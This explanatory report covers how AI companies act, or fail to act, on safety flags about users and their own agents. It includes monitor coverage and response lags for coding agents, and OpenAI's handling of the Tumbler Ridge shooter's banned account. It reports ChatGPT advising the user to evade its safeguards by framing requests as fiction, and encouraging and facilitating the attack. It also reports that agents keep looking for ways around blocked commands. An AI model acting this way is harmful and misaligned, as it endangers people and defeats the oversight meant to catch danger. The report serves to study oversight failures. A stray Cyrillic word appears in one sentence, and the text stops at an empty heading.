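# When AI companies detect danger and do not act: internal safety flags and escalation

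## How a flag becomes an action, and where it can stop

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, check for users who seem to be planning violence, developing weapons or thinking about suicide. They also monitor their own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. A flag is a mark, made by an automated system or a person, that a conversation, an account or an agent's activity may be dangerous.

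Some flags trigger an automatic block on a single answer or command. Larger actions, such as closing an account or calling the police, usually require a person to read the flagged material and someone with authority to decide. The process can stop at any point, and the danger then continues much as if nobody had noticed it.

### From detection to action

Flags usually come from a classifier, a model that scores content for a category of risk, such as violence or self-harm, and flags anything above a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also produces more false positives, meaning flags on people or content that are not dangerous. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists simpler tools that work alongside classifiers: blocklists, reports from other users, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known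 files.

The next step is review, in which a person reads the flagged material and decides what it means and what to do. Software is poor at telling a crime novelist from someone planning a crime, since the two may type much the same sentence, so reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, apply the company's rules themselves, or escalate the case to people in the company with more expertise or authority. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes roughly this sequence for ChatGPT, with investigators taking over the more serious cases. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

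Someone then has to decide whether to act. Decision authority is the power to order an action such as a ban, a referral or a shutdown, and to overrule those who recommend it. Who holds it depends on the action. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the small team that reads threats against other people can ban an account on its own. The decision to call the police can go higher in the company. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees urged the company's leaders to notify law enforcement about a user, which puts executives at this stage in at least one case.

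A referral is a company's own decision to tell the police or another authority about a user without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) traces a referral as a flow of information in five stages, from the conversation to its possible use in court, and distinguishes it from a company's response to a warrant, where the state has the suspicion first. US law lets online providers volunteer the contents of private messages to the police only in certain cases, such as an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether that law covers chatbots at all. A company's lawyers would presumably have a say in a referral, although OpenAI's public description of its process mentions neither lawyers nor executives.

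A flag can lead to no action, a warning, limits on an account, a ban, an alert to a relative, a referral or, for an AI agent, a shutdown. Alerts are the newest of these responses to users. OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a scheme that lets an adult user name another adult, whom OpenAI may notify about a risk of self-harm after an automated flag and a human review. Alerts mostly lead to care, whereas a referral can lead to a user's conversation being used as evidence against them.

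A user can also appeal a ban. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI restores the account, so a second reviewer can undo the first reviewer's correct decision.

### Users and agents

A flag on a user concerns a danger outside the company, which the company must judge from little more than the user's words. It cannot search a house or question anyone. Its strongest response is to refer the case to someone who can, and a mistaken referral may send armed police to the home of someone who was only venting. Cheon and colleagues cite legal scholar Mason Marks's warning that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospital stays.

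The company is in a far better position with its own agents. It can keep a record of what an agent did and intervene without anyone's permission, and a false positive means losing some work. The path from flag to action should therefore be short.

The volume of flags lengthens the path from flag to action. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, compiles figures that Anthropic published about its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. Other AI models filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50 of the transcripts. Earlier that year, in its February risk report, Anthropic described about 10,000 flags a week on its coding agents, from which one of its researchers read some 20 full transcripts as well as machine-written summaries.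 The share of flagged transcripts that a person read in full therefore fell from about one in 500 to about one in 2,000, though the comparison is loose because the monitors may have covered different amounts of activity at the two dates.

Speed is the other difficulty, because an agent can keep working until the company steps in. Pistillo and colleagues split the delay into three lags: from the agent's act to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the flag came 15 minutes after the act and the review three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

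Authority over agents is also split. Staff who receive an alert decide whether to dismiss it or pause the agent. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make larger decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

### Where the path breaks

The simplest failure is that nobody reads the flag. Review teams are small and cannot expand quickly, so a burst of flags creates a backlog. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for reviewers who handle 50 a week, which would take them almost two years. A company would no doubt assign more people in an emergency, though perhaps not enough. Flags may also never reach reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use kept flagged contractor traffic from reaching any review.

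Someone who reads the flag may dismiss it, often rightly. But people who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant, tend to stop taking them seriously, which is known as alert fatigue. Anthropic saw something like it among its own employees, who must approve certain commands before a coding agent runs them. Their checks appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably, the company thought, because almost none of the checks ever turned up anything malicious. These employees were engineers, and trained safety reviewers may well be more careful. But reviewers are also tempted to stop taking flags seriously when nearly all the ones they see are harmless.

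A superior can also reject a reviewer's recommendation to call the police. Outsiders can't tell this apart from a reviewer dismissing the flag, since nobody calls the police in either case, but the two problems need different remedies. Better training might help a reviewer who misreads a threat, but it doesn't help when the reviewer read the threat correctly and a superior with the authority to decide disagreed. The superior is not always wrong, and may know of a legal limit or a series of earlier false alarms.

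Sometimes the company acts, but the action is too weak for the danger. Banning someone who is planning an attack from ChatGPT leaves them with the plan and any weapons they have, and the company can no longer see what they write unless they return under another account. AI agents pose a similar problem. Monitors that block commands generally block them one at a time, and Pistillo and colleagues note that agents keep looking for a way around the block.

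Finally, the report may reach an outsider who cannot use it. The police may get a name and a few alarming lines but no place or time, or they may get so many reports that a serious one waits unread. American platforms already have to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which forwards the reports to police. A 2024 study of that system by Grossman and colleagues, which Cheon and colleagues cite, documented both poor reports and overloaded police. Relatives may also learn too little. OpenAI tells parents only what they need to keep their child safe, which protects the teenager's privacy but may leave a parent frightened and not much better informed.

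### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how these failures combine. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 dangerous conversations in a year, and the company's systems flag 90% of them. Reviewers read 50% of the flagged conversations in time and judge 80% of those to be dangerous. An authorised person then acts on 50% of the cases judged dangerous. In total, the company acts on 180 of the 1,000 conversations.

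| Stage | Rate | Cases left if systems flag 90% | Cases left if systems flag 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90% or 99% | 900 | 990 |
| Read in time | 50% | 450 | 495 |
| Judged dangerous | 80% | 360 | 396 |
| Acted on | 50% | 180 | 198 |

As a formula, with the upright bar meaning "given that":

P(action) = P(flagged) × P(read in time | flagged) × P(judged dangerous | read in time) × P(acted on | judged dangerous)

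= 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.18

So a system that detects 90% of dangerous cases leads to action in only 18% of them. Raising detection to 99% would eliminate nine tenths of the classifier's misses but increase that share only to 19.8%, and perfect detection would increase it to 20%. With detection still at 90%, getting reviewers to read 60% of flags in time instead of 50% would increase it to 21.6%.

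Each rate applies only to the cases that made it through the previous stage. The 80% is a share of the 450 cases that somebody read in time, and good judgement in those cases cannot help the 550 that had already dropped out. The best rate in the chain, or the average of the rates, therefore doesn't show how well the whole chain performs.

The stages also affect one another, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous conversations are among ten million harmless ones, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It then flags 10,000 false positives and 900 real cases, and the reviewers have time to read half of these flags, or 5,450. If the company lowers the classifier's threshold to reach 99% detection, and false positives double to 20,000, the reviewers still read 5,450 flags, which is now about 26% of the 20,990 total. They read about 257 of the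 990 real cases and judge about 206 of those dangerous, and the company acts on about 103. The share of dangerous conversations that the company acts on falls from 18% to about 10%, even though the classifier detects more of them.

A sensible company would have its reviewers start with the highest scores, which would reduce the effect, possibly by a lot. But this would not help with dangerous cases that have low scores, including those the company catches only by lowering the score needed for a flag.

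The chain also ends at "acted on", so it doesn't show whether the action worked. If half of the actions were too weak, or were reports to outsiders who could not use them, the company would have dealt with 9% of the dangers.

### False assurance

Nobody outside the companies can replace the invented numbers with real ones. For flags on users, Cheon and colleagues cite the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who notes that the criteria for calling the police, the number of calls and the error rates are largely undisclosed. Flags on agents are better documented, but unevenly. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that the model that monitors its coding agents caught 91% of 187 made-up attacks, 98% of a set of 46 and all of a set of 37. These results measure only the first rate in the chain. Anthropic wrote in the same report that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught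 a misbehaving model, and that subtler misbehaviour might get past them.

Companies could measure how often their monitors and human reviewers miss problems. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in AI agents' work and counting how many get past both, much as American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The researchers found no public test of this kind on the human reviewers at any AI company.

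False assurance is confidence that a danger is under control because it is being detected, when detection does not reliably lead to action. A high detection rate creates false assurance only when a company, a regulator or the public mistakes the 90% of dangerous cases that are detected for the 18% that lead to action. An unanswered flag does not prove false assurance, because most flags may be harmless, and a company that called the police about all of them would hurt many people. The 18% counts only cases that really were dangerous, and the reviewer does not know at the time which those are.

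The cases therefore have to be judged on what people inside the company knew when escalation stopped. They test whether companies acted on detected dangers reliably enough to justify the confidence placed in detection and, where they did not, whether better detection would have made a difference.

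## Tumbler Ridge: an account banned, the police not told

Tumbler Ridge is a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who lived there, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then went to the local secondary school and killed six more people before killing herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence. The company had considered telling the police and decided not to.

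The early stages of the process worked. An automated system raised a flag, and the people who read it took it seriously enough to argue about it. Who made the decision that followed is still disputed, as is whether a different decision would have saved anyone. The evidence on both points varies in quality. OpenAI has admitted some facts, newspapers have reported others from unnamed sources, and the rest are lawsuit allegations that no court has tested yet.

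### The flag and the ban

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main events in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and the company passed it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policies but did not refer the case because, O'Leary wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

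The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported the internal debate, citing people familiar with the matter. They said Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. This account is press reporting, though OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it had considered a referral. A spokeswoman said the activity had not met the company's criteria, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

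*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, as saying the conversation was so alarming that it triggered an internal review. The review alone is limited evidence of alarm, because human review is the normal step after a flag at OpenAI. The size of the debate is better evidence, because reviewers would hardly have drawn in a dozen colleagues over a case they thought was routine. If the Journal's account is right, the debate also rules out two of the more common explanations for an unanswered flag: that it sat unread in a backlog, or that reviewers dismissed it out of alert fatigue.

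It is harder to say how obvious the danger looked in June. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge's description of a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". It also cites a report in Mother Jones magazine that ChatGPT had advised her on getting past its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. If the June conversations took that form, the reviewers had to judge whether the user was a fiction writer, someone planning violence, or a troubled teenager. That would help explain why a dozen people could read the same posts and disagree.

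### The second account and the attack

At some point after the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. OpenAI has admitted that the account existed and that its system missed it, but the date of the discovery rests on the company's word. One of the lawsuits described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) faults OpenAI for failing to act on the second account. That claim depends on showing that the company knew, or should have known, that the account existed.

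Reports differ on the number of victims. The official list from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP, 2026) has eight names, not counting the attacker's. Six people died at the school: four children aged 12, one aged 13, and a 39-year-old woman whom news reports describe as an educational assistant or a teacher. Van Rootselaar's mother, also 39, and 11-year-old half-brother died at the house. The Government of British Columbia counts 27 wounded.

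Most other figures are early or loosely worded. Police first said that ten people had died, according to a correction to Joannou, Shen and Depner (2026), but later revised the toll to eight killed and 27 injured. Counts of nine deaths include Van Rootselaar. The province's release is slightly inaccurate, since it places all eight killings at the school and mentions five children, while the police list has six.

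### How the ban became public

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after it learned of the shooting. A police spokesman confirmed this only after the Journal had broken the story, in an email quoted by *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

Politicians reacted quickly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence that AI and social media companies held (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. In the letter to the minister two days later, O'Leary disclosed the second account and conceded that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria and would refer the first account if it found it today.

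Fortune (2026) reported the first of the lawsuits, filed in British Columbia in March by the parents of a critically wounded girl. The parents alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack. OpenAI has admitted much less, saying it saw a violation of its policies but no credible, imminent plan.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an apology in the local news outlet Tumbler RidgeLines. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account (NPR). *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

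In his apology, Altman expressed regret for the decision, and OpenAI had already said it would decide differently under its new criteria. But in these statements, neither Altman nor the company conceded that reviewers had misapplied the old criteria or been overruled. The apology therefore leaves open whether staff followed the company's rules, since OpenAI could regret the result even if they did.

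### Who decided

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco a few days after the apology. In September, thirty more people who had been at the school filed complaints with a new allegation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the complaints allege OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled them.

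Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the referral decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not Lehane, and that political and public relations considerations play no part in these decisions. The table compares the versions.

| Question | OpenAI, through O'Leary and Kwon | The Wall Street Journal | The lawsuits, as Bond describes them |
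|---|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers find? | Asserted: no "credible and imminent planning" | Reported: some employees saw a sign of possible real violence | Alleged: the investigations team found a credible threat |
| Did they recommend a referral? | Neither admitted nor denied | Reported: some employees urged leaders to tell the police | Alleged: the team recommended telling the RCMP |
| Who made the decision? | Denied: that Lehane took part. Asserted: that investigators and lawyers report to Kwon | Reported: leaders, without names | Alleged: Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
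| Did public relations matter? | Denied | Not reported | Alleged |
| What did the company do? | Admitted: it banned the account and did not call the police | Reported: the same | Alleged: the same |

These versions conflict less than the parties' tone suggests. When O'Leary writes that "we" found no credible and imminent planning, she is giving the company's conclusion. The company could have reached that conclusion whether the team was unanimous, divided or overruled by its superiors.

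The evidence that somebody recommended a referral is fairly good. The Journal reported it from its own sources before any of the lawsuits were filed, and neither O'Leary nor Kwon has contradicted it in these statements. In December, NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reported from newly released court documents that OpenAI had failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings. British Columbia also alleges in its own lawsuit that leaders refused the review team's advice, although a second plaintiff making the same allegation doesn't add much. Whether the whole investigations team agreed is less certain. The Journal wrote of "some employees", so leaders may have sided with part of a divided team rather than overruled a united one.

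The evidence against Lehane is much weaker. One complaint makes the claim "on information and belief", an American legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not claim to know first-hand. The same sentence leaves open whether Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision. Lehane is not a defendant. Kwon's denial is specific and on the record, and making it during a lawsuit would be reckless if internal emails contradicted it.

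Still, Kwon is not a neutral witness. If the investigators and the lawyers both report to Kwon, the decision was probably made in Kwon's part of the company or above it. Kwon's statement rules out one person as the decision-maker but doesn't identify who made the decision.

Retellings have made it even less clear who made the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarising the Journal, writes that the dozen employees debated and "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities. The Journal itself reported that leaders made that decision after some of the employees urged them to contact the authorities. The difference matters because better training for reviewers would help only if the reviewers made the mistake.

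Overruling a recommendation is not improper in itself. Someone has to weigh the investigators' worry against the user's privacy and the harm of sending police to a family for no reason, and OpenAI told the Journal that it considers both. An executive who hears from investigators and lawyers is a reasonable choice to make that decision. The plaintiffs' allegation would be so damaging if they could prove it because a public relations chief would not be a reasonable choice.

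Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the problem goes beyond which executive made the decision. He told NPR that the case demonstrates the "moral hazard that comes with centralizing authority over safety" at such a company. Moral hazard means that the people who take a risk do not bear the harm it causes, and here the harm fell on a school in another country. Marple is a harsh critic of his former employer and has given no sign of first-hand knowledge of the June decision. But his point holds whichever executive decided, because in every version of events someone inside OpenAI had the final say.

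### What the ban achieved

The ban ended Van Rootselaar's use of that account, enforced OpenAI's rules, and gave the company a record of a user who had broken its policy on violence. It might have been enough for a user who was only testing limits or who lost interest.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, which is the least a ban is supposed to do. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) reports that the documents include advice the chatbot gave her on the day of the attack. OpenAI had closed her first account months before, so the advice presumably came through her second. According to NPR's account of the same documents, ChatGPT encouraged and helped facilitate the shooting.

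The ban probably also made her harder to detect. The reviewers in June had several days of posts on one account. A new account has no history, so a reviewer who receives a flag on it sees only recent messages unless the company's systems link it to the old one. OpenAI says it did not know that the second account's owner had already been banned over posts about gun violence, which was the most alarming fact about that account. A banned user also learns that somebody has noticed, which may make a determined person more careful.

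O'Leary's letter mentions no flag on the second account. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed the conversations, or they may have raised flags that nobody connected to the June case. In the letter, OpenAI promises to strengthen detection of returning users and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence, which suggests that it saw room for improvement in both. The letter doesn't explain how the company found the second account once it had a name. If OpenAI needed only a name, and the first account carried the same one, it might have matched the accounts months earlier.

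Better detection might have made a great deal of difference with the second account, but not with the first, whose conversations OpenAI had already found and read. A reviewer who saw that a banned user had returned to the same subject would have had stronger grounds for a referral than anyone had in June, and might have had them much closer to the date of the attack.

This doesn't mean OpenAI should have left the first account open. That would have let the company keep seeing the conversations, but it would also have meant knowingly serving someone whom some of its own staff thought dangerous. The problem was that OpenAI lost sight of the user when it banned her, and it did not alert anyone else.

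### Whether a call would have prevented the attack

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit, as quoted by Weichel, that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The word "could" makes this easy to defend. The stronger claim, that a call would have prevented it, depends on what the police would have done with the information and whether the effect of their response would have lasted until February.

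A warning would have reached police who already knew of Van Rootselaar. Officers had gone to the house several times over the previous few years because of concerns about her mental health. The Western Standard quotes Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commander in British Columbia, as saying that police seized firearms under the Criminal Code during a visit about two years before the attack. It also reports that some of the visits involved firearms and self-harm. Police had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act, and Global News reports that some of these apprehensions led to a hospital stay. She had left school about four years earlier, so teachers had little chance to notice anything.

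This history is the best argument for calling the police. OpenAI was trying to judge from text alone whether a threat was credible. Credibility depends heavily on whether the person can get a weapon and whether they have been in crisis before, and the RCMP knew something about both. Only OpenAI could bring the two sets of information together, because the police did not know her conversations existed and could not ask about them.

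The history also weakens the usual worry about sending police to the home of someone harmless, because a mistaken referral would have meant one more visit to a house that officers already knew. But OpenAI could not have known that in June, and its rules have to work for users it knows nothing about.

Officers had responded to earlier concerns about her, so the RCMP would probably have visited if a report had reached the officers who knew the family. A report from San Francisco might not have reached them, because OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police only after the attack. If it had, the police would have had three main ways to reduce the danger.

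The police could have detained her. CTV News reports that police in British Columbia can apprehend someone they consider a threat to themselves or others and take them to hospital, where the person can be released after 72 hours following an assessment. Doctors can hold a patient for longer by renewing a certificate, and an expert quoted by Global News says there is no limit on the total time as long as the renewals continue. But a three-day stay in June would have ended months before the attack in February. Detention would have prevented the attack only if it had led to months of treatment or supervision, and her earlier apprehensions had evidently not prevented it. The conversations might have persuaded doctors to take her case more seriously this time, but the doctors might equally have seen a distressed teenager who said she had been writing fiction.

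Police could also have taken the guns, which looks more promising. Van Rootselaar's firearms licence had expired in 2024 and she had no guns registered in her name, according to police statements that the site Unpublished (2026) reproduces. But RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) records that after the attack officers seized two firearms at the school and others at the house. Canada's "red flag" laws, as Global News (2026) calls them, allow the removal of guns where there are concerns about someone's mental health.

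Police had already seized guns about two years before the attack, but their lawful owner petitioned to have them back and succeeded. Owners have a legal right to apply for this, according to Elenore Sturko, a provincial legislator and former RCMP officer quoted by CJDC-TV. A second seizure could have ended the same way, although the court would also have had ChatGPT conversations about gun violence to consider, which should have made the owner's case harder.

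According to the RCMP's update, police had never seized the shotgun they believe she used at the house or the main gun she used at the school, so these were not the guns they had returned. Three days after the attack, they did not know where the school gun came from. If both guns were in the house in June 2025, a search might have found them. If she got the school gun in the autumn, a June search would not have found it, and only continued monitoring of her would have helped.

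If told, the police could still have investigated. In archived posts described by the Journal, she appears at a gun range and claims to have made a cartridge with a 3D printer. She had also built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. An officer with her name and the flagged conversations could have looked for this material, which is far more alarming together than any one piece alone and might have justified a search warrant. But it is unclear how much of it existed in June, and a small police force cannot watch someone indefinitely because of things they have written.

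A warning close to the attack would have avoided most of these problems. Police would have needed only to keep her from guns for hours or days, which they had the power to do, and would not have needed treatment to work. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes how little information officers had that day. One caller reported an erratic driver leaving the Van Rootselaar home in a damaged car, and another complaint reported two bodies in the home. The second account was active that day, but for a warning to help, OpenAI would have had to flag the conversation, read it, decide what to do and reach the right police station before she got to the school. Linking the accounts some weeks earlier would have been more realistic, and the failure to do so may have mattered as much as the decision in June.

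A referral in June would have improved the odds of preventing the attack, perhaps substantially, but nobody can say that it would have prevented it. Police had already intervened several times without stopping it. A referral would still have been worth making, even if it was unlikely to succeed, because it would have required very little of OpenAI and was the only step available to the company that could have brought the conversations to people with the power to enter the house.

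Both sides in the lawsuits have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI wants the cases heard in Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that the company says much of the evidence about causation is there, with police, mental health providers and school officials. This is true, but it also draws attention to everyone's failings except OpenAI's. British Columbia is suing even though its own mental health system had treated the attacker, so it has an interest in people believing that one call to the police would have been enough to prevent the shooting.

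An official answer may take years. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* reports that the timing depends on when the police and the coroners finish their own investigations, and that the coroners have a backlog. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). An inquest could help most with the question of prevention by establishing when Van Rootselaar got the gun she used at the school, and what officers saw and decided on their last visit to the house.

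## OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, before and after the shooting

OpenAI did not report Jesse Van Rootselaar to the police because, it says, her case fell below its referral threshold, the level of risk a case must reach before the company contacts them on its own initiative. Staff were already arguing about that threshold in summer 2025, and the company has since lowered it. The shooting alone doesn't show whether the threshold was too high, because it applies to every user whose conversations reach a reviewer, and most of them will never attack anyone.

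### The meeting in summer 2025

In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on a meeting at OpenAI the previous summer, where staff discussed about ten sample cases. The investigators wanted the company to alert the authorities more often. *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' short summary of the Journal's report, puts the company's referrals at the time at 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. According to the Journal, the lawyers and Sam Altman also stressed the harm of over-enforcement, meaning calling the police about people who are not dangerous.

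Fifteen to thirty referrals a year is one every 12 to 24 days. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), so OpenAI reported at most about one user in 27 million each year. The total was small enough for senior people to discuss every serious case individually, but it doesn't prove that the company was too reluctant to report users, since nobody knows how many were dangerous. Ten more referrals, the number of sample cases, would have increased the yearly total by between a third and two thirds.

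The Journal contrasted a student in Tennessee, whom OpenAI reported, with a teenager in Texas, whom it did not. Two cases can't show that the company applied its rule inconsistently, because the difference may lie in what each of them wrote. But the Tennessee case shows that OpenAI was willing to call the police about a student under the old rule. Both sides at the meeting therefore accepted that the company should report some users, but disagreed about how sure it had to be before calling the police.

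### What the old test required

In her letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary described the old test as "credible and imminent planning". A case had to meet both conditions. OpenAI's published procedure does not define either word, but in ordinary usage a threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they are likely to do so soon.

If a user writes that he will kill his neighbour tonight, but the text is obviously a short story, the threat is imminent on its face but not credible. A user who is serious about attacking a school next winter poses a credible threat that is not yet imminent. The второй case is close to Tumbler Ridge, where the attack came about eight months after the flag. Nobody has established that Van Rootselaar had decided to attack by June. If she had, a reviewer could have believed everything she wrote and still concluded, correctly,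 that no attack was imminent.

There are some good reasons to require that a threat be imminent. US law lets providers voluntarily disclose private messages in an emergency, which probably influenced OpenAI's wording, and police can do the most with a warning that comes hours or days before an attack. Waiting for imminence makes sense if the company keeps monitoring the user, but OpenAI's standard response to violent users was to ban them, which kept it from seeing later conversations in which a vague plan might become an imminent one.

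O'Leary's word "planning" narrows the test further, because people can be close to violence without having planned it in a chatbot conversation. Even real preparation may look innocent. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026) describes court documents about the gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, and in one he asked what time the student union was busiest. The question contains no threat, and plenty of students could have asked it to avoid the crowds.

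OpenAI denies responsibility for that shooting and says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida prosecutors have subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting crime. The threshold OpenAI uses in practice for calling the police may therefore become public through the courts before the company publishes it.

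### What the revised test changed

The revised criteria allow for a user who, in O'Leary's words, "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. Reviewers can now recommend a referral when some or all of these details are missing, if the rest of what they see suggests that the person may soon be violent.

OpenAI's stated standard for calling the police has hardly changed. Its April 2026 procedure requires an imminent and credible risk, as did the threshold that NDTV reported in the week after the attack. But the evidence that reviewers need has changed. If a user wrote about gun violence for several days without naming a victim or a date, a reviewer applying the old test would have looked for a plan and found none. The revised test lets the reviewer consider what sort of person writes like this for days and whether that person seems likely to act.

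This makes the test better at catching people who keep their plans vague, but also less predictable. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a conversation contains a target, means and timing, but they may easily disagree on whether there is "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", the wording in OpenAI's published procedure. A reviewer could fit almost any very angry user into that phrase. With looser criteria, the result depends more on who applies them and who can overrule that person.

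OpenAI's public descriptions have also become firmer about what happens once a case meets its criteria. In 2025, according to Gizmodo's summary of the policy, a human reviewer who found an imminent threat to others could report the user to law enforcement. In the 2026 version, OpenAI states that it notifies law enforcement in such cases. This is still the company's own account of its practice, which it can change at any time, but the new wording leaves less room for a case to meet the criteria and not be reported.

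O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the attack that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the revision seems to have started before the shooting. She gives no date for when the looser criteria took effect, and they may have come too late to apply before the attack. But if they were in force by early February, OpenAI's records contained a banned user who met its current criteria for referral. Her letter mentions no attempt to review earlier bans. Such a review would have been fairly small if the company had limited it to cases that staff had seriously considered referring, because a company that made at most 30 referrals a year can't have had very many cases that a dozen people debated and then decided not to refer.

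O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account today is an important admission, because it means the company now thinks its old threshold excluded a case it should have included. But this statement calls for some caution too. It was easy to write once everyone knew what the user had done. A rule that covers Van Rootselaar's June conversations also covers everyone whose conversations look equally bad, and the statement doesn't include an estimate of how many people that is.

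### The procedure published in April 2026

 OpenAI published its procedure on 28 April 2026. The criteria in it are the ones O'Leary had described two months earlier, so the post is useful mainly for the steps around them:

1. Automated systems look for signs of harm in what users write and how they behave. Besides classifiers and blocklists, they include reasoning models, which work through a problem before giving an answer.
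2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context, with limited access to information about the user.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case or gives it a low priority, finds a violation of the rules, or escalates it for closer review.
4. If the user has committed an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones.
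5. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria".
6. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The ban is the only step for which OpenAI gives any indication of speed. It sets no time limit for reading a flag, finishing an investigation or contacting the police, which is odd for a procedure that depends on the word "imminent". OpenAI could follow the published steps and still contact the police four days after a case met the test.

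OpenAI also doesn't identify who makes the final decision. Its post uses "we" for whoever notifies law enforcement, which could mean an investigator, a lawyer, Jason Kwon or Altman. The post doesn't explain what happens when reviewers disagree with each other or with their superiors. Leaders could therefore still refuse a referral that some staff had urged, as the Journal reported they did in June 2025. The looser criteria make a refusal less likely in a similar case, but they don't give reviewers more power to contest one.

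Users can appeal a ban, but nobody can appeal a decision not to call the police, because the people it might endanger don't know about it. The post gives no formal role to staff who disagree with such a decision, though they are the natural check on it.

OpenAI may well have internal deadlines and a named decision-maker that its public post doesn't mention. It has a good reason to keep its detailed criteria private, since a careful attacker could use them to stay just below the threshold. But that reason doesn't apply to rules such as a one-day limit on investigations or a requirement that a particular executive give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation, because knowing them wouldn't help anyone evade detection.

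### Referrals since the change

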